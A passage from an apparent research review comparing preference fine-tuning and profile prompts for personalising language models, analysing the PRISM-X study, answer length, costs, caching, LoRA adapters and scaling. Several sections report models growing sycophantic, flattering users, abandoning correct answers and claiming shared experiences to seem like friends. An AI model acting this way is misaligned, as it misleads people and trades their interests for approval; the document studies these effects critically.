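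Participants also rated how likely it was that each model knew their preferences. The personalised model scored 7.0 points above the control, and the pooled model scored 5.5 points above it despite having no information about the user. The prompted model, which was given a description of the user, scored 3.9 points below the control. In 79% of cases, people most liked the answer they found most personalised. They seem to have called an answer personal largely because they thought it was good, so their sense of personalisation is poor evidence that a method has learned anything about its user.

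### How little the personal part added

Pooled training raised ratings by three-quarters as much as personalised training did, leaving a difference of 1.46 points. When people ranked the two trained models, they placed the personalised one higher 51% of the time (95% interval 49% to 53%).

Even the 1.46 points may be too high because of technical errors. In 6.7% of conversations, an error message replaced at least one answer, and the pooled model had more of these errors than the others. An error on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points and raised the ratings of the other models in the same session by 1.7 points each. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for errors statistically in their main analysis and reported five alternatives in an appendix. The table shows the gain over the control under the main method and four of the alternatives.

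| Treatment of errors | Personalised | Pooled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 6.30 | 2.26 | 4.04 |
| Main analysis | 5.78 | 4.33 | 1.46 |
| Leave out conversations with errors | 6.23 | 5.33 | 0.90 |
| Leave out whole sessions with errors | 6.23 | 5.55 | 0.68 |
| Leave out participants who met any error | 6.20 | 5.79 | 0.41 |

The personalised model's lead in ratings shrinks as the analysis excludes errors more completely. The main estimate has a standard error of 0.68, and if the last three differences have similar standard errors, none of them would be significant. The lead in first choices hardly changes when whole sessions or affected participants are left out, but it was only borderline significant to begin with (p = 0.054 after correction). Personal training probably has a small benefit, but it is hard to rule out no benefit at all.

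Kirk and colleagues had expected pooled training to suffer because PRISM's participants have contradictory preferences. It didn't seem to, and they suggest that people share enough preferences for most of them to benefit. They also point out that the pooled data included these same participants' choices, so if people returned to the same topics in the same style, the pooled model may already have suited them in particular. People whose choices weren't in the data might then gain less from the pooled model than these participants did, and more from having their own parameters.

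The amount of data may matter too, since the training had so few ratings per person to learn from. A limit of 50 words also leaves a model little room to vary its responses from person to person. The averages don't show who benefited. Li and colleagues' theorem predicts that pooled training serves people with unusual tastes worst, so the benefit could be small on average but larger for a minority.

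### Most of the prompt's penalty came from the 70B model

The main analysis combines the four versions of the prompted model, and the main text describes the differences between them as minimal. An appendix table shows a large one. Participants rated the prompted 70B models 6.0 points lower than the prompted 8B models (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8), which is as big as the personalised model's whole gain. The estimated ratings, for conversations without errors, were:

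| Model | Summary | Demographics only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 70B | 52.3 | 51.4 |

The 70B models were also less likely to give the favourite first answer, with odds 0.70 times those of the 8B models. They also did worse in the final rankings, but the difference wasn't significant. A footnote reports mean ratings of 59 for the summary and 52 for demographics, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.9-point difference in the appendix. The footnote's means look much more like the averages for the two model sizes.

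The 7.9-point gap that Kirk and colleagues report between pooled training and prompting includes whatever made the 70B models less popular. Prompted models scored 3.6 points below the control on average, and the 70B prompted model scored 6.0 points below the 8B one. If half the prompted conversations used each size, the 8B model scored about 0.6 points below the control and the 70B model about 6.6 below. A penalty of 0.6 is too small to distinguish from none, so the profile prompt seems to have had little effect at 8B, while pooled training gained 4.3 points. The gap between pooled training and prompting at that size, $D(8\text{B})$, is therefore about 5 points.

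The 6.6-point gap is between the prompted 70B model and an 8B control, so it doesn't measure the effect of prompting at 70B. Kirk and colleagues didn't test an unprompted 70B model. If one would have scored 60, adding the profile lowered its score by about 8 points, but if it would have scored 50, the profile raised it by about 2. They didn't fine-tune a 70B model either, so the experiment also doesn't measure the gain from fine-tuning at that size.

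It's not clear why people liked the larger model less. It may have kept more strictly to the 50-word limit or followed a mediocre profile more faithfully, either of which could have made its output worse.

The prompts in PRISM-X may not have been good. Kirk and colleagues describe them as unoptimised. They publish the data for one participant, a retired man whose description of how an AI should behave was entirely about the value of teamwork. GPT-4o's summary of him adds that he likes clear, factual, well-structured answers, which is true of nearly everyone. The summary is also very similar to the sample profile in GPT-4o's instructions, so either the sample came from this man's data or GPT-4o copied the sample. PRISM-X didn't include trained summaries like those of Nam and colleagues, which had been far more informative than GPT-4o's. The fuller summary gained less than a point over bare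 demographics, which suggests that it contained little the model could use.

### Longer answers

The prompted models' first answers averaged 262 characters, the control's 306 and the two trained models' 355. At about six characters per word, that is roughly 44, 51 and 59 words. All of the models had instructions to write around 50 words, so on average the trained models went over that length and the prompted models stayed under it.

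People liked longer answers. An extra 100 characters in the first answer went with 1.57 times the odds of being the favourite. The prompted models' answers were 44 characters shorter than the control's, which at that rate would give them 0.82 times the control's odds. The actual figure was 0.80. Length alone would give the trained models' answers 1.25 times the control's odds, and the actual figures were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one.

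Kirk and colleagues also repeated their main analyses with length included. The odds and ratings in this table are relative to the control.

| Model | Odds of favourite first answer | Adjusted for length | Odds of ranking first | Adjusted for length | Rating | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.70 | 1.19 | +5.8 | +3.3 |
| Pooled | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.19 | +4.3 | +2.5 |
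| Profile prompt | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −3.6 | −2.0 |

After the adjustment, the prompted model does as well as the control in first choices and rankings, and its rating penalty falls by nearly half. The adjusted rankings and ratings should be read with some caution, because people talk longer to a model they like, so the total length of a conversation is partly a result of their preference. First answers don't have this problem, since the model writes them before the conversation develops.

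Kirk and colleagues suggest, based on the personalised model's remaining lead, that fine-tuning captures preferences people can't put into words. The first choices give this some support, because the personalised model keeps a small advantage and the pooled one doesn't. The rankings don't support it, because both trained models have the same odds of ranking first once length is included. Pooled training alone could therefore explain any advantage that remains in the rankings.

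The profiles may have shortened the prompted models' answers. According to his summary, the retired man favors responses that are "informative and concise" and rejects ones that are "overly verbose". If other summaries were similar, the models were sometimes prompted to give the short answers that participants then marked down.

### Specific, agreeable and friendly answers

To find out what else fine-tuning had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Specificity means giving concrete details that fit the user's situation. Sycophancy means agreeing excessively, flattering the user and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking means presenting itself as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming to have had the same experiences as the user. Opinionatedness means taking clear positions. They then estimated how many points ratings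 rose or fell with each trait, holding the other traits and length constant.

| Feature | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Change × points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length (hundreds of characters) | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0 |

The last column, a rough calculation from their estimates, adds up to about 6.0 points. The two trained models together scored 6.9 points higher than the control and the prompted model together, so these few features could account for most of fine-tuning's advantage. But the estimates are only correlations. For example, a participant who enjoys a conversation may reveal more about themselves and so get more specific answers.

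If the calculation is roughly right, two-thirds of the explained advantage comes from answers being longer and more specific, both of which are easy to ask for in a prompt. Preference fine-tuning in PRISM-X therefore seems mostly to have taught the model things that anyone could express but that the profile prompts left out, rather than things people can't express. A fairer comparison would have used a prompt written by someone who had looked at what PRISM's participants tend to choose, telling the model to be concrete and to write about 60 words.

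The other third is less welcome. Participants rewarded sycophancy and relationship-seeking, and training on their choices increased both. Kirk and colleagues describe a cycle in which preference data record what wins approval, training amplifies it and people approve of the result. The levels were still low, with the personalised model averaging 3.1 out of 10 for sycophancy, but a two-minute chat can't show the effects of using such a model for a year. Kirk and colleagues also cite evidence from other experiments that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act considerately towards others. Higher ratings in PRISM-X therefore reflect what people liked at the time, which may differ from what is good for them.

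### Is preference training to blame for sycophancy?

Other recent work suggests that preference fine-tuning is often a minor cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models after each stage of training. They measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice, for instance by accepting a doubtful premise. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after preference training.

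| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, which had raised the self-image scores from between 41% and 53% in the pretrained models to at least 74%. Yang and colleagues also found that the datasets most closely associated with sycophancy inside each model all came from the supervised stage. They argue that developers' choices of training data are more to blame than users' preferences.

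Results depend heavily on the choice of test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate more than doubled during OLMo 3 7B's DPO stage, so it must have started below 50%. But this model was already above 60% on each of Yang and colleagues' tests, so the two papers must be measuring quite different behavior.

These results are consistent with PRISM-X, which started from a finished instruct model and added human choices, whereas the preferences used to train OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came largely from models. Human choices may push a model harder towards agreement, but how hard varies with who is choosing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the chosen and rejected answers in three sets of human preferences. In the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues'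 project, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to capture diverse values.

Users were often right, and agreeing with them was appropriate. The datasets differed most when users were wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. A developer could therefore reduce unwarranted agreement by choosing whose preferences to train on.

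Profile prompts carry a similar risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to draw out agreement, many containing claims that a good answer should challenge. Placing a profile that matched the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised the rate, even when it was with a different person, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that only 5.5% of sycophantic responses were specific to a few profiles. Most questions that produced a sycophantic response did so for many different users. Having information about the user, regardless of what it is, seems to make a model more agreeable.

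In PRISM-X, the prompted models had the lowest sycophancy scores of the four. The difference may come from the conversations, since participants discussed what they liked and few tested whether a model would endorse a mistake. Shorter answers also leave less room for flattery. The effect also varies by model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Neither method is clearly safer on this evidence, because fine-tuning raised sycophancy when people chatted freely and profiles raised it when users were wrong.

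### What people will accept

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising an AI on how useful each was, how comfortable they felt with it and how much control it left the user. The scores below are averages of the three ratings, out of 100.

| Source of information | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
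| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Physical reactions, recorded by camera | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the top two methods active, because the user deliberately provides the information, and call the rest passive. Active methods averaged 74 and passive ones 52. People thought chat history was nearly as useful as the active methods, but it lost most of its points on comfort and control.

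Kirk and colleagues note that personalised fine-tuning fits these attitudes well, since it learns from ratings. But people found written instructions, which are a form of prompting, the most acceptable method. They objected to inference from their personal details, which developers can avoid with either method. PRISM-X's demographic prompt was probably a poor choice, because it relied on one of the less popular sources and gave the model little information. No version of the prompt used only the participant's own instructions.

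### Simulated participants

Much of the research on personalisation uses a language model in place of each user. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play every participant, with the person's demographics, values and written preferences in its prompt. In one condition, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In another, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

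The simulation worked well on average, with GPT-4o's estimates of the four models' overall strength correlating at 0.98 or higher with the human results in both conditions. GPT-4o ranked the models in the same order as people did when it held its own conversations, but swapped the two trained models when it only read transcripts. A high correlation across only four models is a weak test, though. GPT-4o's preference for long answers was also about as strong as people's, so it could rank the models correctly without any insight into individual preferences.

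Its predictions for individuals were poor. The last two columns show how often the model in the first position and the model in the last position, on the screen or in the prompt, were ranked top. Without position bias, each figure would be 25%.

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite as the participant | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |
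| GPT-4o, from the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| The participant | 68.8% | 24.1% | 28.6% |

Participants gave their highest rating to the model they had just ranked first 68.8% of the time. Since people are not fully consistent, no simulator could be expected to match them every time. GPT-4o still fell far short of 68.8%, even when it had the person's real conversations.

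The simulated users didn't talk like people either. They averaged 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy towards the model, compared with 1.2 for the participants. Their messages averaged 2.3 out of 10 for sounding natural, compared with 7.3 for the participants' messages. They tended to bring up universal basic income or remote work, while the participants also asked about abortion and the war between Israel and the Palestinians.

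These habits changed how the models behaved. With real people, sycophancy grew on both sides. When the user became one point more sycophantic, the trained models' next reply was 0.15 points more sycophantic. Users also became more sycophantic in response to sycophantic models, but by less. With simulated users, the models became slightly less sycophantic as the user became more so, so a developer who tested only on simulated users could miss the escalation.

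Simulated users can also exaggerate the benefit of personal training. When GPT-4o played PRISM's participants in Li and colleagues' test, the personalised model's lead over the pooled one was much larger than with the real participants. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison is a reason for caution about results that no person has checked, including Nam and colleagues' high win rate for profile prompts on PRISM.

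## What does each method cost, and when does training pay off?

Prompting costs little to set up but adds tokens to every call, while most of the cost of preference fine-tuning comes at the start. The computation needed to train a small model is cheap, and a busy service can recover its cost within about 100,000 calls. Dedicated hosting and preference data collected from people cost far more, and they can push the break-even point to tens of millions of calls. The number of calls needed to recover the cost of computation doesn't depend on model size, but a larger model recovers the cost of the data in fewer calls.

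### What a developer pays for

| Stage | Prompting | Preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Writing and testing the prompt | Preference data, computation, testing |
| On every call | Extra input tokens | Few or no extra tokens |
| While the service runs | Space in the context window | Hosting for separate weights or adapters |
| When the underlying model changes | Testing again, perhaps rewriting | Training and testing again |

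Context space used to be a serious constraint. The longer profile prompts in PRISM-X averaged 581 tokens, which would have filled 28% of GPT-3's window. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens, so a profile of that length would fill 0.06% of its window. Space now matters mainly for people with long histories.

The cost of testing is easier to overlook. A team has to retest a prompt whenever it edits the text or the underlying model changes. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, points out that ordinary software tests run almost for free, while every test of a prompt costs money. The cost grows with the number of test cases, the samples per case and the model calls per answer. With 200 cases, 5 samples per case and 3 calls per answer, one test run takes 3,000 calls. Dingler suspects that this expense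 is why many teams test too little. Skipping tests is risky because a provider's update can change how a prompt works. Dingler cites one fixed task on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions.

Trained models need testing too, but a developer who hosts open weights decides when the model changes. The disadvantage of training is that LoRA matrices fit only the weights they were trained with, so they can't be reused with a new model as a prompt's text can. The preference data can still be reused. PRISM's participants rated answers from 21 models available in 2023, and Kirk and colleagues used those ratings to train Llama 3.1, which Meta released a year later.

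Tests with people cost more than tests with a program. PRISM-X paid its 530 participants £12 an hour for a session that averaged 52 minutes, about £5,500 in total.

### What PRISM-X's cost plot leaves out

Kirk and colleagues plotted each personalised model's mean rating against the number of input tokens it needed for personalisation. The fine-tuned model needed 10 soft tokens per user. The demographics prompt needed 175 tokens on average and the summary 581, or 17 to 58 times as many. Neither matched the fine-tuned model's rating. They conclude that fine-tuning is both more effective and more efficient.

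The plot counts only input tokens, so it leaves out training, data collection and hosting. It also leaves out the pooled model, which needs no extra tokens and scored only 1.5 points below the personalised one.

The 7-point gap between the two prompts' ratings probably reflects model size, so the summary's 406 extra tokens seem to have had almost no effect. Token counts also leave out the extra computation a larger model needs for each token. Processing 175 tokens on a 70B model takes about 2.6 times as much computation as processing 581 on an 8B model.

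Fine-tuning also changed how much the models wrote, which affects cost. For each of the three older models listed in Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. At about four characters per token, the trained models' first answers were 12 tokens longer than the control's, and the prompted models' were 11 tokens shorter. This table converts those differences into input tokens at that price ratio.

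| Model | Extra input tokens | Effect of answer length | Total per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0 | +61 | 61 |
| Personalised | 10 | +61 | 71 |
| Demographics prompt | 175 | −55 | 120 |
| Summary prompt | 581 | −55 | 526 |

The personalised model's longer answers cost six times as much as its soft prompt. When the cost of output is included, the summary prompt costs about 7 times as much per call as the personalised model, and the demographics prompt costs 1.7 times as much. Fine-tuning still has the lower running cost, but by much less than the plot suggests. Prompting a model to write longer answers would also raise its cost.

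### The break-even in computation

Processing a prompt token in a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training with DPO takes about $8N$ operations per token: $2N$ to process the token, $4N$ for the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, and $2N$ to run the frozen reference model over the same text.

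Suppose the training data contain $D$ tokens and the trained model needs $k$ fewer tokens per call than the prompted one. One pass through the data costs $8ND$ operations, and each call then saves $2Nk$. The number of calls needed to recover the cost of training is

$$n = \frac{8ND}{2Nk} = \frac{4D}{k}.$$

Suppose there are 20,000 preference pairs, and each answer and its input total 300 tokens, which makes $D$ 12 million. Replacing the 581-token summary with 10 soft tokens gives a $k$ of 571. After about 84,000 calls, the shorter prompts would have saved as much computation as training used. If PRISM's 1,500 participants shared the model, that would be 56 messages each. Each of PRISM-X's four models answered only about 6,000 messages, too few to reach this point.

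LoRA takes about 67% as much computation as full fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's software guide *LoRA Without Regret*. It saves computation in the backward pass, which doesn't have to calculate changes to the frozen weights. DPO with LoRA therefore takes about $6N$ operations per token, which lowers the break-even to 63,000 calls.

Prompt length matters much more. Training takes about 290,000 calls to pay off against the demographics prompt, but 1.6 million against a 30-token instruction to be concrete and write about 60 words. That instruction might have captured much of what fine-tuning taught the models in PRISM-X. Prompts also tend to accumulate text that does nothing. Dingler ran a small automatic prompt search in which the winning prompt included some of the rewriting model's deliberation, which every later call would have had to process.

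$N$ cancels from the formula, so a larger model increases the computation for training and prompting in the same proportion. Size matters if training lets a developer use a smaller model. If a fine-tuned 8B model can replace a prompted 70B one, and a typical call processes 500 tokens in total, each call saves computation on all 500 tokens. After about 12,000 calls, these savings equal the computation used for training. PRISM-X's participants rated the trained 8B models above the prompted 70B ones, though other 70B models or better prompts might have done better. For many developers, using a smaller model may save more computation than shortening the prompt.

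### Caching makes long prompts cheap

Providers can store the intermediate results a model computes for a prompt and reuse them in later calls that start with exactly the same tokens. Anthropic charges 125% of the normal input price to store a prompt and 10% of the normal input price to reuse it. A prompt used 100 times in quick succession would cost about 11 times its normal single-use price, instead of 100 times.

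If caching cuts the cost of the extra tokens to a tenth, the break-even rises tenfold, from 84,000 calls to about 840,000. eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* reports a larger discount for that model, with reuse of a cached prompt costing 2.5% of the input price, compared with 10% on other Claude models. At that rate, a 581-token profile costs about as much as 15 uncached input tokens, which is close to the 10 that PRISM-X's soft prompt used. The provider's own costs may fall by less than the price does, since the stored results take up memory and the model still has to read them for every new token.

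Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 only cache prompts of at least 512 tokens, so the 175-token demographics prompt would be too short to cache by itself. At the 10% rate, reusing the cached 581-token summary would cost less than sending the demographics prompt uncached. A developer can get around the minimum by caching the profile together with other instructions or with the conversation.

Caching works only if the start of the input stays the same. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends putting fixed material such as the system prompt first and the growing conversation after it. A profile fits best between the instructions that all users share and the conversation. If the developer edits the profile halfway through a 5,000-token conversation, the model has to process the whole conversation again. Retrieval causes the same problem when it puts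 new facts about the user near the top of every request. Putting them at the end avoids most of the reprocessing.

Providers also keep stored results for only a limited time. Someone who sends one message a day might never reuse a cached profile, so the developer would pay the 25% surcharge without getting the discount. The discount is therefore worth most in long conversations and in agents that make many calls in a row.

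### Preference data cost more than computation

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) compared the cost of training data with the cost of training on it. They rented a GPU for about $1.75 an hour and could fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on about 10,000 examples an hour, which comes to $0.000175 per example. Their appendix gives $0.00001, apparently by mistake. They cite a price of $0.67 for one human preference judgment, nearly 4,000 times the $0.000175 cost of training on an example. A judgment from GPT-4o cost them $0.0011.

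At those prices, 20,000 human judgments would cost $13,400 and 20,000 from GPT-4o would cost $22. If input tokens for a small model cost $0.25 per million, using 571 fewer would save about $0.00014 per call. It would then take 94 million calls to recover the cost of the human judgments and about 154,000 to recover the cost of GPT-4o's. However, GPT-4o's labels record its own preferences, so they may be good enough for teaching a model to be specific but provide little information about what a particular person wants.

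Model size does affect this part of the calculation, because the data cost the same whatever model they train. If token prices rise in proportion to size, training saves about nine times as much per call on a 70B model as on an 8B one, and the savings on the 70B model cover the cost of the human data after about 11 million calls. Training is therefore more attractive financially for a larger model, provided the same data still produce as large a gain.

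A developer who starts from a pretrained model must also divide the budget between preferences and demonstrations, which are example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues did more than 1,000 training runs on models with 1B to 8B parameters, using budgets of up to 20,000 examples. The tasks were summarisation, general helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

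With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best, but larger budgets did better with a larger share of preference examples. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, matched the results of 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations. A developer who chose the wrong split could therefore pay for four times as many examples to get the same result.

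Spending nothing on demonstrations also hurt performance, especially in mathematics. Putting less than a tenth of the budget into them improved results on GSM8K by 15–20%. In one test question, two pairs of heels cost $33 and $66, and together they cost $5 less than a pair of boots. A model trained only on 10,000 preference pairs repeated the same meaningless sum line after line, while a model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference pairs correctly answered $104. The pretrained model rarely worked through problems step by step, and DPO probably made this harder to learn because it penalizes moving away from the reference model.

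These splits assume that a demonstration and a preference cost the same. That is roughly true for human work, where a demonstration is estimated to cost $0.50 to $1.00. With GPT-4o, a demonstration costs about twice as much as a preference. Raghavendra and colleagues tried price ratios from 10 to 1 in one direction to 5 to 1 in the other. They found that most of a large budget was still better spent on preferences unless demonstrations were much cheaper.

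Instruct models have already had supervised training, so their developers can probably spend nearly all of their budget on preference training. When only a few dozen example answers are available, putting them in the prompt may work better than training on them, as Zhao and colleagues found for first replies from Llama 3.1 8B.

### Serving many versions of one model

Hosting also adds to the cost of a trained model. A prompted model can run on machines that a provider shares among customers, but a fully fine-tuned one needs its own copy of the weights in memory. Renting a GPU at $1.75 an hour costs about $1,280 a month, whether or not anyone uses the model. At $0.25 per million tokens, saving 571 tokens per call would cover that rent only at about 9 million calls a month. For a small service, hosting could easily cost more than training.

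Adapters largely solve this problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* explains that one server can hold many LoRA adapters in memory and use them in the same batch of requests. The server runs the shared weights on all users' tokens together, then adds the small correction from each user's adapter. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, support this.

Adapters take up far less memory than full copies of a model. A rank-8 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 22 million parameters, by Thinking Machines Lab's count, and takes up 44 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the full model. Adapters for a thousand users would need 44 gigabytes, while a thousand full copies would need 16,000. A soft prompt is even smaller, at about 80 kilobytes for ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, and all users share the same model weights.

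LoRA also makes training easier to run. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as generating text with the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than generation. Kirk and colleagues' batch settings imply that they trained on just two GPUs.

Thinking Machines Lab found that, despite these savings, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on supervised datasets of ordinary size and in reinforcement learning, though the experiments didn't include DPO. Matching full fine-tuning depended on adapting the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even when they had as many parameters.

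The adapter settings in PRISM-X may have limited its fine-tuning results. Kirk and colleagues list layer names that Llama 3.1 doesn't use, such as "fc_in" and "fc_out". If their software skipped the names it couldn't find, as common LoRA software does, the adapters covered only part of the attention layers. In that case, adapting the other layers too might have improved the results for about the same money.

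### Plotting gain against total cost

A developer can compare the options by estimating how many calls the model will handle before it is replaced, calculating each option's total cost for that many calls, and plotting gain against cost. An option is dominated if another costs no more, gains at least as much, and is better on at least one of the two. The remaining options form the cost–benefit frontier, and the choice among them depends on how much a further gain is worth.

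The table applies this to PRISM-X, using rating points as the gain. The assumed costs are $13,400 for human preference data, $10 for computation and $0.25 per million input tokens, with output tokens at five times that price. The table excludes labour, testing and dedicated hosting. The gains for the two profile prompts are rough estimates for the 8B model. The short prompt is hypothetical. It adds 30 tokens, produces answers as long as the trained models', and has an assumed gain of 3 points.

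| Option | Gain | Extra cost, 1 million calls | Extra cost, 10 billion calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Demographics prompt | about −1 | $30 | $300,000 |
| Summary prompt | about 0 | $130 | $1.3 million |
| Short prompt (assumed gain) | +3 | $23 | $228,000 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | +4.3 | $13,425 | $166,000 |
| Personalised fine-tuning | +5.8 | $13,428 | $191,000 |

The control is a better choice than either profile prompt at any number of calls, because the prompts cost more and gained nothing. Training becomes cheaper than a profile prompt past the break-even points given earlier, but a developer would do better to drop the prompt.

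At a million calls, the short prompt would be on the frontier. It would gain about two-thirds as much as pooled fine-tuning for less than 1% of the cost. At 10 billion calls, both trained models would dominate it. The short prompt becomes more expensive than pooled fine-tuning only after about 1.8 billion calls, so most services would choose training for its larger gain rather than to save money. If the preference data were free, pooled fine-tuning would become cheaper after about 1.3 million calls.

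In the table, personalised fine-tuning costs only $3 more than pooled fine-tuning and gains an extra 1.5 points. That extra gain is uncertain, and if it is really zero, the pooled model dominates because it costs less. The plot should therefore show confidence intervals, and an option shouldn't count as dominated when the difference in gain could easily be due to chance.

Participants' bids give a rough idea of whether the extra gain is worth paying for. They offered $0.33 a week more for the pooled model than for the control. If users really paid that, about 780 subscribers would cover the $13,425 in a year.

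## Do results from small open-weight models hold for frontier systems?

Training methods found on small models have worked on models a few times larger, but it is still unknown whether the gap between prompting and preference fine-tuning carries over to frontier systems, partly because PRISM-X fine-tuned only an 8B model. Most of the differences between small models and frontier systems should favour prompting. However, predictions from small models have errors about as large as the gains in question, and at least one harmful effect of fine-tuning appeared consistently only above 200B parameters. Outsiders can't train most of the newest closed models on preferences, but they could run the comparison on open-weight models with several hundred billion parameters.

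### What is different at the frontier

Better instruction following should favour prompting, since a prompt works only as far as the model follows it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scores that well-trained models can reach for a given amount of pretraining computation. With $10^{24}$ operations, roughly enough to train an 8B model on 20 trillion tokens, the estimated score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, is 83%. Pretrained models score far below what post-training can reach on this test but come close to it on a test of knowledge. A frontier system therefore probably follows most simple instructions. But following instructions doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what the person wants, which may have been the main problem with the profiles in PRISM-X.

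Frontier developers have also already done a lot of preference training, which should reduce the gain from adding more. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides indirect evidence. In this Anthropic experiment, an AI agent prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. About 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. So a little data can change a frontier model a lot before the developer has finished training it. But a customer would start from the released model, and the experiment didn't train that model on the 2,400 examples.

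The developer also trains the model for users in general, so fine-tuning it on a particular group's choices may improve it further. Meta had already trained PRISM-X's control model on preferences, and pooled fine-tuning still raised its ratings by 4.3 points.

Long context windows and memory favour prompting, because a developer can supply a person's actual conversations instead of a short summary. A PRISM participant's few conversations would fit easily in a current model's window. The evidence that models use such material well is weaker. Irrelevant trivia in the prompt made GPT-5 mini much worse at mathematics, and information about the user can make a model too agreeable.

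When a model reasons before answering, advice on how to reason loses much of its value, as Khan's "Prompting Inversion" suggests for one restrictive prompt. But reasoning could make profiles more useful, because the model can work out what a profile implies for the question. In Ding and Ito's test of writing as a particular person, prompting the model to reason first worked better than giving it example replies on GPT-4o mini, but worse on Qwen3 14B. The effect of reasoning on preference fine-tuning is less clear, because a person's choice between two final answers gives the model little information about which reasoning step led to the better one.

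Finally, frontier systems have less room to improve on most benchmarks, which limits the gains that both prompting and preference fine-tuning can show, without favouring either. Direct comparisons between answers are less affected, since people can still prefer one good answer to another.

### Extrapolating from two points

It is tempting to take a trend in small models and extend it. With a 32B reward model, Hou and colleagues found an average gain from RLHF of 4.4 points at 9B and 1.9 points at 200B. The larger model is about 22 times the size of the smaller one, or 1.35 powers of ten, so the fall per tenfold increase in size is

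$$\frac{4.4 - 1.9}{\log_{10}(200/9)} = \frac{2.5}{1.35} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}.$$

Another tenfold increase would leave a gain of about 0.04 points at 2,000B. Someone could conclude that RLHF is useless for the largest models.

That conclusion depends on assuming a straight line. A curve in which each tenfold increase in size removes the same proportion of the gain also fits both points exactly, and it predicts a gain of 1.0 point at 2,000B. A curve that levels off after 200B would predict 1.9. The straight line also implies that RLHF would lower scores by 1.8 points at 20,000B, and two positive gains are little reason to believe that.

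The straight-line prediction also magnifies small measurement errors, because it is 1.74 times the gain at 200B minus 0.74 times the gain at 9B. If each gain had a standard error of 0.5 points, the prediction would have a standard error of 0.95 points and a 95% interval from −1.8 to 1.9. The top of that interval equals the gain at 200B, so the data couldn't rule out that the gain stops declining beyond that size.

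The fixed 32B reward model is another reason not to extrapolate the trend to much larger models. It would be tiny next to a 2,000B model, and a developer would presumably use a better one. Even a correct prediction would apply only to problem-solving tests, not to what people would prefer.

### Predicting a gain from many models

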